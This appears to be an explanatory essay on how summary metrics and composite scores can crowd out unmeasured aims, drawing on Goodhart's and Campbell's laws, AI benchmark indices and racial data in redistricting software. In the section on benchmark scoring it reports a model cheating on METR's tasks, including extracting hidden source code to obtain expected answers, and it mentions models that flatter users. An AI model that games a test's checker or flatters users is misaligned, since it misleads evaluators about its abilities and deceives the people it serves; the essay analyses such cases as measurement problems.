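# How a Single Displayed Number Steers Decisions, and What Happens to Aims It Does Not Measure

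## What a summary metric is, and what it means for one to crowd out other aims

A summary metric is a single number computed from one or more measurements and used to compare options. Exam grades, credit scores and unemployment rates are examples. Such numbers let people compare unlike things and avoid a lot of argument. But since at least the 1950s, writers on management, economics and social policy have suspected that relying on them harms whatever they leave out, and a few famous sayings express that suspicion.

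A mapmaker drawing electoral districts on a computer might move a boundary two streets north and see the Black share of the district's voting-age residents, displayed in the corner of the screen, rise from 48.7% to 50.2%. She keeps the change. Children on those two streets now live in a different district from the school they attend, but no figure on the screen measures that.

An AI team might have to choose between two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. One averages 71.4 on the team's tests and the other 70.8. A tester thinks the higher-scoring version flatters users, but the team has no test for flattery and releases that version.

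Both scenes are invented, but they have real counterparts in REDAPPL, the program that showed Texas mapmakers racial composition as they moved district lines in the early 1990s, and in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2025. In each scene, something that nobody measured turned out badly. Did the number cause that, or would it have happened anyway?

### Metrics, aims and proxies

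An aim is something the decision-maker or organisation wants, whether or not anyone measures it. The mapmaker may want Black voters to be able to elect the candidate they prefer, and may also want to keep neighbourhoods whole and her map out of court. The AI team wants a model that is useful and honest. Most of these aims are hard to measure directly, so people use a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the aim. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator in nearly the same way, as a set of statistics that can stand in for something nobody can measure directly, and notes that people often use the word for any data on social conditions.

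A measurement becomes a proxy when someone uses it to judge something else. The Black share of a district's adults describes the population, but a mapmaker may use it to estimate the chance that Black voters will get their candidate elected. A share of 50.2% can be accurate and still mislead the mapmaker about that chance.

No single number covers everything an organisation wants, and even the uses of a number pull apart. Public managers measure performance for eight different purposes according to Behn, in *Why Measure Performance?*, among them budgeting, motivating staff and learning what works, and he holds that no one measure suits all eight. So it helps to ask where in the course of a decision the number makes a difference. There are four such points:

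1. Someone builds it. They choose what to measure and how to combine the results, and anything they leave out is gone before anyone looks at a screen.
2. People look at it. A figure that updates as they work can pull their attention, even if nobody's pay depends on it.
3. Someone attaches a reward or a penalty to it, such as a bonus or a budget. The people whose work it measures now have a reason to raise it, by good work or by other means.
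4. Someone picks options by it, keeping whatever scores highest.

These can occur separately. The mapmaker gets no bonus for reaching 50.2%, so if the figure steers her, it probably does so through her attention. Picking by score doesn't require the things being scored to respond to it. If the AI team saves forty checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects for whatever the tests pick up, including luck. An experiment on bonuses is therefore a poor guide to a display that carries no bonus, and abolishing the bonus doesn't affect a team that picks the top score out of forty.

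### Displacement, neglect and open priorities

Displacement, or crowding out, means that an unmeasured aim ends up worse served than it would have been without the metric. Neglect is milder, because the metric directs no attention to the aim but leaves it no worse served than before. The two look much alike from inside an office, since in both cases the number is on display and nobody mentions the other aim in meetings.

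Openly deciding to put the measured aim first is also different from displacement. A legislature may announce that it wants a majority-Black district and will accept an odd shape to get one. The displayed figure helps the mapmaker draw a less compact district, but the loss of compactness results from the legislators' deliberate choice. A rough test is to show the people in charge what they gave up. If they say they knew and would do it again, they had a priority. If they didn't know, displacement may have occurred. The test is imperfect because people can easily convince themselves afterwards that they intended the result, and sometimes an aim becomes the priority only because a number for it was available.

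Let U₁ be how well an unmeasured aim fares with the metric in use, and U₀ how well it would have fared over the same period, with the same people, without the metric. Displacement means that U₁ is lower than U₀. U₀ can't be observed, because it describes a situation that never happened. A metric can also leave an unmeasured aim unharmed, if U₁ equals U₀, or help it, if U₁ is higher.

What people usually have instead is a rising score next to a failing aim. Suppose an employment office starts counting interviews in January. By December the staff hold 30% more of them, while monthly placements of people who have been out of work for over a year have fallen from 40 to 30. That looks damning. But suppose too that the town's largest factory closed in the spring:

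- If placements would have fallen to 30 without the count, the count did no damage.
- If they would have fallen to 22, the extra interviews did the long-term unemployed some good.
- If they would have fallen only to 36, the count displaced something, and the damage is six placements a month rather than ten.

The count can also displace placements while they are rising. In a boom, placements might rise from 40 a month to 45 when they would have reached 55 without the count, a loss of ten a month.

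"Without the metric" could mean with a different metric or with somebody's judgement, and judgement does not necessarily serve an aim better. The psychologist Campbell remarked in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that administrators who choose applicants by lottery feel they are "playing God", but don't feel this way when they use their own "incompetent and partisan" judgement. A metric may displace an aim compared with a wise and attentive manager's judgement, but protect the same aim compared with a lazy manager's.

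The most direct way to estimate U₀ is to show the number to some people, chosen at random, and withhold it from others. Even this comparison can be biased if more people drop out of one group than the other. Campbell describes a New Jersey experiment with guaranteed incomes in which 25.3% of the control group dropped out over three years, against 6.5% of the group that received the most money. That gap was large enough to create an apparent effect where there was none. He still thought such biases were smaller and easier to estimate than those of more casual comparisons.

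### Where the idea comes from

V. F. Ridgway set out the worry in a short 1956 article, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*. According to a summary by the accounting professor Martin, Ridgway grants that quantitative measures are useful, but criticises managers who apply them indiscriminately and trust them too much because they know little about the measures' effects. He then examines single measures, multiple measures and composites, and finds cases in which each kind hurt the organisation's overall performance.

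Martin's list of single-measure cases includes one about public employment interviewers. Campbell later told a similar story, taken from the sociologist Peter Blau. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, they held quick interviews that did little good. When it rated them by the number of people they placed, which is closer to the office's purpose, they still worked on the easiest cases and passed over those who most needed help.

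One possible remedy is to add more measures. But according to *Quantifying performance using multiple measurements*, a set of reading notes on Ridgway, a worker with several measures and no overall figure has to rely on judgement to weigh them against each other. A composite measure has set weights, but somebody has to choose them, and the choice can vary by year and place.

Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports Ridgway's most quoted point, that people are likely to read a measure as a definition of what is important in the job, even when managers introduce it purely for information. This claim is about attention and doesn't depend on a reward. Of the early versions of the idea, it is the closest to the mapmaker and her screen. But Ridgway supported it with cases, which seldom show what would have happened without the measure.

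Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, came to the subject through monetary policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". According to the first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for a monetary aggregate, a particular measure of the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash would explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the aggregates the banks had targeted.

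At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a law that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He described it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. McIntyre (2000) cites a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks can sell something similar that the target doesn't count. *Goodhart's law* adds that the authorities themselves want to be able to announce a success, so they may ignore manipulation of the figure when they notice it.

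Whether or not it was a joke, the observation allows a better comparison than most of the anecdotes now cited as examples of it. The untargeted aggregates went through the same oil shock, so they serve as a rough stand-in for U₀. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reports a 1985 study by Andersen that made this comparison across several developed economies and found that each country's targeted aggregate related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. The comparison still has a weakness, because the banks had picked the aggregates with the best records, and anything picked for an unusually good record will tend to look worse afterwards, with or without pressure.

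Goodhart's claim is also narrower than a claim of displacement. He claimed that a relationship between two numbers breaks down, so that the proxy stops being informative. His law does not cover whether inflation ended up higher than it would have been without a target.

Campbell joined the two ideas. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, and Dartmouth College published it as an occasional paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), three years before the journal version. Most of it is about how to run fair tests of social programmes. Near the end he states two "pessimistic laws", which people now quote as one: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

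His police example shows why the distinction matters. Some departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. One response, which fits the first law, was to leave complaints off the books until someone had solved them. That makes the statistic less accurate but may leave policing much as it was. Another response was to offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably had not committed. Only this response looks like displacement, because it makes the justice system itself work worse.

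The same paper describes a school case in which both happened. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test-score gains taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests may well be good indicators of achievement when teachers are teaching for general competence, but that they lose their value and distort teaching once the score becomes the goal.

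He called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and some of it is an inference about trust. He noted that people in Chicago trusted census figures and suspected election results, although officials guarded the voting far more carefully. He attributed this to how the numbers were used. Votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had until recently used the census so little that for decades they neglected their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each count. He wanted outside watchdogs, and he assumed that several indicators, all openly imperfect, would do better than one, though he added that Ridgway doubted it.

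The sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, from the anthropologist Strathern (1997). She was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* and, as McIntyre notes, following an earlier restatement by Keith Hoskin. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's original and makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote that a statistical relationship "will tend to" collapse under pressure, whereas Strathern wrote that any measure "ceases" to be good once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, unlike Strathern's version, allows for degrees, with more use bringing more corruption.

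Strathern's own example is the 2.1, the upper second-class degree in Britain. The more universities and students expect a 2.1, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. This could happen because examiners have become more generous, because lecturers drill students for the exam, or because students have learned more than they used to. The grade becomes a worse measure in all three cases, but in the last one nobody has lost anything. So a measure can get worse without any aim suffering. Strathern also made a stronger charge about audit as a whole, which she wrote "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

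Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, argues that measures of human performance were never neutral, even two centuries ago when the idea of accountability was new. He rejects the view that a measure works well until someone turns it into a target. If he is right, the measure was already shaping behaviour before anyone set a target, so those years are a poor guide to how an aim would fare without the metric.

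## How many measurements become one number

Someone who builds a summary metric has to choose its components, put them on a common scale, weight them, and combine them by some rule. Another competent person could make any of these choices differently, and sometimes the choices alone determine which option ranks first.

The Intelligence Index is a useful example because its maker, Artificial Analysis, publishes most of the steps in the calculation. The company tests AI models and computes the index from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index, in use since November 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for a quarter of the total.

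### Choosing and scaling the components

The index mostly covers work with English text. Artificial Analysis also tests models on other languages, speech and images, but reports those results separately, so a large improvement in Swahili would not raise a model's index score.

Each component has its own scoring rule, which already merges many measurements. In AutomationBench-AA, a model carries out office tasks across simulated business applications. It gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but zero for the whole task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, 68.5% under this rule, though Astra completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of the tasks. Both figures come from the same runs, and Artificial Analysis uses the 68.5% in the index.

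Then there is the matter of scale. Nobody can sensibly add years of life to dollars of income, so the builder picks a low and a high value for each component and converts every measurement to its position between them:

rescaled value = (value − low) / (high − low)

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes to compare countries' health, education and income, converts each measurement to a scale from 0 to 1. A life expectancy of 20 years counts as 0 and one of 85 years as 1, so 65 years scores about 0.69. For income, the programme takes logarithms first, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 per person adds as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000. This choice of formula builds in a substantial assumption about what money is worth to people.

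The choice of range also affects how much a component matters. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces Elo ratings, which are borrowed from chess and estimate strength from head-to-head results. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. At the benchmark's 15% weight, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points, and the published weight would still be 15%.

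### Weights as exchange rates

The most common way to combine the components is a weighted mean:

S = Σ wᵢmᵢ

Here mᵢ is the score on component i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If component 1 rises by one point, S rises by w₁. A fall of w₁/w₂ points in component 2 cancels that gain. The ratio w₁/w₂ is therefore the exchange rate between the two components, and it is the same whether component 1 rises from 20 to 21 or from 95 to 96.

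The Intelligence Index includes a fairly important rate of this kind. One of its benchmarks, AA-Omniscience, tests factual knowledge, and Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the total to accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucination (inventing answers). A model that gains one point on accuracy and loses two on avoiding hallucination keeps the same index score. That rate may suit a pub quiz, but a hospital would probably want a different one.

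Anything that nobody measured has a weight of zero, so no change in it can move S. The invented AI team with checkpoints at 71.4 and 70.8 would pick the higher-scoring one however much it flatters users. If the team added a flattery test with a weight of 0.1, leaving 0.9 for the old average, the lead from the old average would shrink from 0.6 points to 0.54. The choice would then reverse if the higher-scoring checkpoint did more than 5.4 points worse than the other on the flattery test.

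An aim with zero weight may still improve along with the measured ones, so a zero weight alone does not mean the aim has been displaced. The formula can't show whether the aim improves, because it leaves that aim out.

Weights matter most when each option is better at something. Suppose option A scores 90, 50 and 70 on three components, and option B scores 70, 75 and 68. With equal weights, B wins by a point:

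- A: (90 + 50 + 70) / 3 = 70
- B: (70 + 75 + 68) / 3 = 71

Now give the first component half the weight and the other two a quarter each:

- A: 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 = 75
- B: 0.5 × 70 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.25 × 68 = 70.75

A now wins by more than four points, although neither option has changed. A weight well below one half would also have put A ahead. If the other two components share the remainder equally, A leads once the first component's weight passes about 0.365, and few people could explain why a weight should be 0.33 rather than 0.37.

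The third component hardly affects the result, because A and B differ by only two points on it. Similarly, a benchmark on which all the leading models score near the maximum may keep its official weight but add almost nothing to the differences between their overall scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, from the index in September for this reason.

### Averages that a weak component pulls down

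In a weighted mean, a strong component can make up for a weak one at a fixed rate, with no limit short of the end of the scale. A builder who dislikes that can use the geometric mean, which multiplies the components and takes a root. For three equally weighted components it is

G = (m₁ × m₂ × m₃)^(1/3)

and with unequal weights each component has its weight as an exponent. If any component is zero, G is zero. More generally, a point is worth more in a component where the option is weak. With equal weights, one extra point on A's second component, where it scores 50, is worth about as much as 1.8 extra points on its first, where it scores 90.

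| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 70 | 71 |
| Arithmetic mean, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 75 | 70.75 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| Geometric mean, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 73.0 | 70.7 |

A's 50 lowers its score more under the geometric mean, so B's lead at equal weights grows from one point to almost three. But A still wins when the first component gets half the weight. The geometric mean limits how much a strength can offset a weakness, but someone still has to choose the weights.

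In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Under the old rule, a country with component values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 scored 0.7, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three. Under the new rule, the first country scores about 0.62. The programme also replaced some of the education and income indicators that year, so a country's change in rank in 2010 doesn't show the effect of the new formula alone.

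The new rule sets trade-offs between health and income that not everyone would endorse. In a poor country that scores 0.6 for health and 0.3 for income, a gain of 0.01 in income now offsets a loss of about 0.02 in health, where the old rule would have traded them one for one. In a country that scores 0.9 on both, the rate is still one for one, so health counts for less, relative to income, in the poor country. This follows from giving more credit for improving the weakest score, but it might surprise someone who welcomed the change because it stops high income from making up for early death.

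The Intelligence Index uses the arithmetic mean, which favors uneven models compared with the geometric mean. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The geometric mean of these four scores is about 23.7, while a model with 26 in every category would get 26 by either method. Raschka warns against rebuilding the official total from his category values, because Artificial Analysis freezes some inputs that he reads later, but here their simple average matches it almost exactly.

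### Choices that disappear behind the finished number

Builders often publish these decisions in full, but problems arise when other people quote the number without them. Three cases from 2026 show how much information can be lost.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a 50% time horizon for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and the same runs produced three very different results:

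| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Which figure is right depends partly on what the reader wants to know. Counting cheating as failure estimates what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success comes closer to what the model can get a checker to accept by any means. Excluding the cheating attempts also affects the estimate. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

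METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. A reader who sees only one of the numbers can easily conclude something else. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks either below it or far above it depending on how METR counts the cheating. METR distrusts any estimate of 16 hours or more because only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take that long.

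Even the standard figure doesn't show whether a model failed honestly or cheated and got caught, because both receive the same mark. METR reported the cheating in prose, but readers can't tell from "11.3 hours" that it happened.

With ARC-AGI-3, the missing information concerns the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The benchmark is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

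On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can continue from earlier work. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

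The harness also changes how much reasoning effort appears to matter. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which was cheaper to run at every level. Someone who saw only the Provider Adapter results might conclude that reasoning effort makes almost no difference in these games.

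ARC Prize labels both results, but people repeated the numbers without the labels. They compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the mix-up and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain. OpenAI had complained about the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, it would reach about 23%, so the harness probably explains only a modest part of the reported gap.

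The Intelligence Index has a different problem, which is that its scale keeps changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 61 when the model came out in July. The score rose to 63 in August, after Artificial Analysis changed the AI models that grade some of the answers and updated one set of tasks. On version 4.3 in September, the model scored 51. By the time Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* marked the model as deprecated, its score was 44. A plot of these scores would suggest that the model got steadily worse after August, although it was mostly the test that had changed.

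Artificial Analysis has been adding harder tasks and more private ones because old benchmarks stop separating the best models and developers may tune their models to public questions. The Decoder reported an earlier drop in the top score, from 73 to 50, when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor in January. The name "Intelligence Index" has stayed the same, but none of the nine benchmarks in version 5.0.1 was in version 4.0 in the same form. Several are revised editions.

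Rankings are steadier than scores, but they can also shift. On version 4.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis then replaced two benchmarks that together carried 15% of the weight, and within days the two models were tied at 53. Fable was better at long office projects and scientific coding, and Astra at terminal work and office automation, so the comparison resembles A and B above. Astra led by 59.1% to 52.0% on one of the new benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a gap worth 0.7 index points at the benchmark's 10% weight. The index gives no weight to running costs, so the tie doesn't reflect that Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26.

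### Why people build such scores anyway

Combining measurements into one number can still be reasonable, because some decisions require a single choice. A team that wants a default model has to pick one, and a state has to adopt one map. Picking an option ranks it above the others, even if nobody writes down a formula. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, advises teams to use a single evaluation number so they can choose quickly.

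Leaving the weights unstated doesn't get rid of them. Imagine a committee that distrusts scores, talks through options A and B, and picks A. It has accepted a 25-point loss on the second component in return for 20 points on the first and 2 on the third. If the members were trading the components off at fixed rates, those rates must satisfy

20w₁ + 2w₃ > 25w₂

Equal weights don't satisfy it, since 22 is less than 25. So the committee gave the second component relatively less weight, perhaps without noticing, and next month it may do the opposite. When the weights are written down, anyone who objects can at least say which one is wrong and recompute the ranking.

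Published weights can also differ by purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often real tasks in each field require a capability. The finance and accounting index gives AA-Briefcase a weight of 30%, twice its share of the general index. An accountant choosing a model has good reason to prefer that ranking. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the general index may not suit every use, but calls it more useful than any other overall comparison of language models.

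This is a good argument for being explicit, but it doesn't show that every choice needs a weighted total. If one option is ahead on every component, any positive weights will put it first, so nobody needs to agree on the weights. People also don't have to trade everything off at fixed rates. The committee might refuse any option that scores below 55 on any component, which rules out A. No fixed set of weights in a weighted mean would reproduce that rule in every case.

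A team that relies on judgement can also consider things nobody has measured. If a tester thinks a model flatters its users, she can say so in a meeting and the others can take it into account right away, though they may well ignore her. A team that has committed to following the formula can't give her concern any weight until someone builds a test for it.

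## Districting software that shows racial composition as lines move

Someone drawing electoral districts on a computer can see a new figure after every change to the lines, so each figure can influence the next change. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, scores an AI model after its developer has built it.

The mapmaker picks a census block, the smallest area for which the US Census Bureau publishes population counts, and moves it from one district to another. The program recalculates the racial percentages for both districts. She looks at the result, then keeps the change, undoes it, or tries another block.

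Suppose a district has 100,000 voting-age residents, 48,000 of them Black. Its Black voting-age population (BVAP), usually given as a percentage, is 48%. The mapmaker wants a Black majority, so she replaces a block of 2,000 adults, 200 of them Black, with a block of 2,000 adults, 1,800 of them Black. Then she makes a second swap of the same kind.

| | Voting-age residents | Black voting-age residents | BVAP |
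|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 48,000 | 48.0% |
| After one swap | 100,000 | 49,600 | 49.6% |
| After two swaps | 100,000 | 51,200 | 51.2% |

Each swap adds 1,600 Black adults to the district, raising the Black share of its voting-age population by 1.6 percentage points. If the neighboring district is the same size, its Black share falls by 1.6 points, so any gain for Black voters in one district may mean a loss for those in the other.

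If the two blocks she moved out made up half of a neighbourhood, the screen doesn't show that she has divided it. She can see the district's shape, so she'll notice if it has a long, thin extension, but she'll notice a divided neighbourhood only if she knows the area.

Real census blocks are usually much smaller than these, so she would need more moves but could stop much closer to her target. After the first swap, she needs a net gain of only 401 Black adults to pass 50%. A mapmaker who works in small steps and stops once she has a majority will end up barely above 50%, and lawyers have learned to look for figures like 50.2%.

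Even a mapmaker without a target may be prone to quantification fixation, psychologists' term for a tendency to favour whatever appears as a number. But in the cases that reached the courts, the mapmakers usually had legal or political reasons to care about race before they opened the program.

### REDAPPL and the Texas map of 1991

The 1990 census entitled Texas to three more seats in Congress. The legislature wanted new districts with Black or Hispanic majorities, partly to comply with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the federal law against racial discrimination in voting. Six voters sued over the map, and in *Bush v. Vera* (1996), five U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down three of the districts.

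The mapmakers' main tool was REDAPPL, which laid racial and other data over a map and updated a district's racial statistics after every change to its lines. It held racial data for each block, but party registration and past votes only for each voter tabulation district, an area about the size of an election precinct. Before 1990, racial data had been broken down only to the census tract, which is much larger than a block.

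If a mapmaker wanted to split a precinct, REDAPPL could show her how the two halves differed by race, but it had only one figure for party across the whole precinct. The trial court found that the mapmakers took full advantage of the racial detail. Borders jumped from one side of a street to the other in ways that looked arbitrary but connected minority populations.

A split precinct doesn't prove much by itself, because mapmakers have to split some precincts to give congressional districts almost exactly equal populations. Better evidence is a hook that District 30, based in Dallas, extended into Collin County. Every precinct or part of a precinct inside the hook was more than half Black and Hispanic, while those around it were less than a quarter. Yet seven of the eight precincts that the hook wholly or partly covered had Republican majorities, so a mapmaker looking for Democrats would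 have drawn it differently.

Justice O'Connor wrote the lead opinion for a plurality of three justices. She noted that Texas had compiled detailed racial data but had apparently not tried to compile equivalent data on communities of interest, meaning residents with ties such as shared media, transport, schools or churches. The map's defenders later argued that District 30 united such a community. But legislators did not have most of the supporting data in any organised form when they created the district, much as the invented mapmaker couldn't see the neighbourhood.

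Incumbents complicate this story a lot. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who went on to win District 30, first proposed a fairly compact district that was 44% Black and split no counties or voter tabulation districts. It would have put five other members of Congress in districts they didn't represent, and the legislature quickly abandoned it. Neighbouring Democrats also fought, with partial success, to keep Black voters in their own districts. About 97% of Black voters in the Dallas area voted Democratic.

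The final District 30 was 50% Black. Half of its residents lived in a core in south Dallas, and the rest in seven straggling segments. If incumbents in neighboring districts keep nearby Black voters, a mapmaker who has to reach 50% must find others farther away. Both the incumbents and the 50% target affected the lines, but nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed.

Texas told the Justice Department in its submission that some proposals had been more compact, but that none reached the 50% Black population the community considered necessary. By the rough test for telling an open priority from displacement, the loss of compactness in District 30 looks mostly like a priority, since the people in charge knew what they were giving up. The official summary of the ruling also describes administrative problems for local election officials in Districts 18 and 29, around Houston,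 where the lines did not follow city limits and precincts. If nobody considered those problems beforehand, they fit displacement better.

The displayed Black share was also a poor guide to whether Black voters could elect Black representatives. Texas raised that share in District 18 from 40.8% to 50.9%, but the state's side said that Black voters had always succeeded in electing Black representatives in the old district. If so, 40.8% was already enough, and the extra ten points made those wins safer without adding representation.

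Texas mapmakers also used race as a proxy for party. Johnson wrote to the Justice Department that they had kept changing the lines to protect Democratic incumbents by "spreading the Black population". They had block-level figures for race but not for votes, and in Dallas race predicted votes extremely well. The plurality objected more to this use of race than to the computer. It wrote that sophisticated technology was no more objectionable in drawing majority-minority districts than in drawing others. It relied on three findings together, and did not treat the racial data alone as enough to condemn a map. Texas had neglected traditional criteria, had committed itself from the outset to majority-minority districts, and had exploited racial data of unprecedented detail.

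That early commitment makes it hard to blame the display. The plurality cites a study by Pildes and Niemi that rated Texas's 1980 map about average for compactness and its 1991 map among the worst in the country. Texas gained REDAPPL's block-level racial data between the two maps, but it also gained three seats, and the trial court found that incumbents had influenced the plan to an unprecedented extent. The software probably made District 30's shape much easier to draw. No one knows whether mapmakers would have drawn something similar without the live figures, working more slowly and with coarser data.

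### When the percentage becomes a rule

Alabama's legislature went further and made the percentage a rule. After the 2010 census, many of its majority-Black state districts had too few residents. The legislature decided to add people while keeping each district's Black share about the same, because it believed the Voting Rights Act required this. In Senate District 26, it added 15,785 people, only 36 of whom were white.

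The Supreme Court ruled in *Alabama Legislative Black Caucus v. Alabama* (2015) that the legislature had asked the wrong question. The law protected Black voters' ability to elect their preferred candidates and did not require any particular percentage. The justices thought a drop from 70% to 65%, for example, was very unlikely to significantly affect that ability. They sent the case back to the lower court.

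The Alabama legislature had a reasonable aim, but it held a related measurement, the racial percentage, steadier than that aim required. A clerk with a paper table could apply the same rule, but software makes it much easier to follow because a mapmaker can test hundreds of blocks in an afternoon and keep only the ones that hold the percentage steady.

### Two readings of the same screen

The Texas and Alabama legislatures admitted that they had used race, but South Carolina's denied it, so the argument there depended on what the mapmaker had looked at.

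Federal courts no longer hear complaints that a map favours one party too much, but if race predominated in drawing a district, the state must meet a very demanding test to keep it. More than 90% of Black voters in South Carolina support Democrats, so a map that removes Democrats from a district will also remove many Black voters, and vice versa. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state by six votes to three.

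After the 2020 census, South Carolina's District 1 had about 88,000 too many residents. Republican legislators also wanted to make it safer for their party. They moved about 53,000 people in and 140,000 out, mostly by transferring a large part of Charleston County to District 6. These changes raised the projected Republican vote by 1.36 points to 54.39%, and the Black share of the voting-age population from 16.56% to 16.72%.

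Will Roberts, the legislative staffer who drew the map, testified that he used only political data to draw it and considered the racial figures afterward, to check that the map complied with the Voting Rights Act. Justice Alito accepts this in his majority opinion. He asks why Roberts would take the legal risk of using race as a stand-in for party when he had voting data for areas smaller than a precinct, which also reflected turnout.

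Justice Kagan's dissent draws on Roberts's testimony under cross-examination. While he drew, a statistics window at the bottom of his screen showed the Black voting-age population and updated after each change. A colleague of his testified that users could set up the software in many ways and did not have to display race. So somebody had chosen to show it, and Roberts never explained why. Kagan wrote that it would have taken "the self-restraint of a monk" to ignore such useful information.

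She also answered Alito's question by pointing out that white voters in South Carolina switch parties more often than Black voters do, so a Black resident was more likely to vote Democratic in the next election than someone who had voted Democratic in the last one. Even with good election data, a mapmaker who wanted a safe Republican seat could still gain by looking at race.

The two accounts could both be true, because a figure can be on a screen all day without anyone acting on it. Roberts may also have had an innocent reason for displaying the racial data. He had looked at such data in the 75 to 100 localities where he had worked before, and he may simply have left the window where it always was. In that situation, though, a display might influence someone who doesn't mean to use it. Neither opinion needed to consider that possibility, because the justices were arguing about whether he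 had used race on purpose.

Kagan found it suspicious that the district's Black voting-age population (BVAP) percentage hardly changed when the new lines moved roughly a quarter of its population. Alito replied that this was a side effect of the mapmaker's partisan goal. The maps in evidence leaned Republican at about 17% BVAP, were toss-ups at 20%, and leaned Democratic at 21% to 24%. If race and party are that closely linked, holding either one steady nearly fixes the other, so we can't tell from the steady BVAP which figure the mapmaker was watching.

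Jordan Ragusa, an expert for the challengers, tried to separate race from party statistically. He found that the mapmakers had moved out 62% of precincts with more than 1,000 Black voters, but only 41% of those with more than 1,000 Biden voters. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because a precinct with over 1,000 Black voters is probably more Democratic than a typical precinct with over 1,000 Biden voters. Ragusa also ran a regression that controlled for precinct size and Biden votes, and race still predicted which precincts were moved. The majority objected that he had ignored whether a precinct was close enough to the border to move. Kagan answered that almost every precinct was, because District 1 was a thin coastal strip. She seems to be right about the geography, but even a perfect regression would show only that the lines tracked race. Roberts could have drawn such lines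 without the software's racial display, since he knew the racial make-up of individual precincts from memory.

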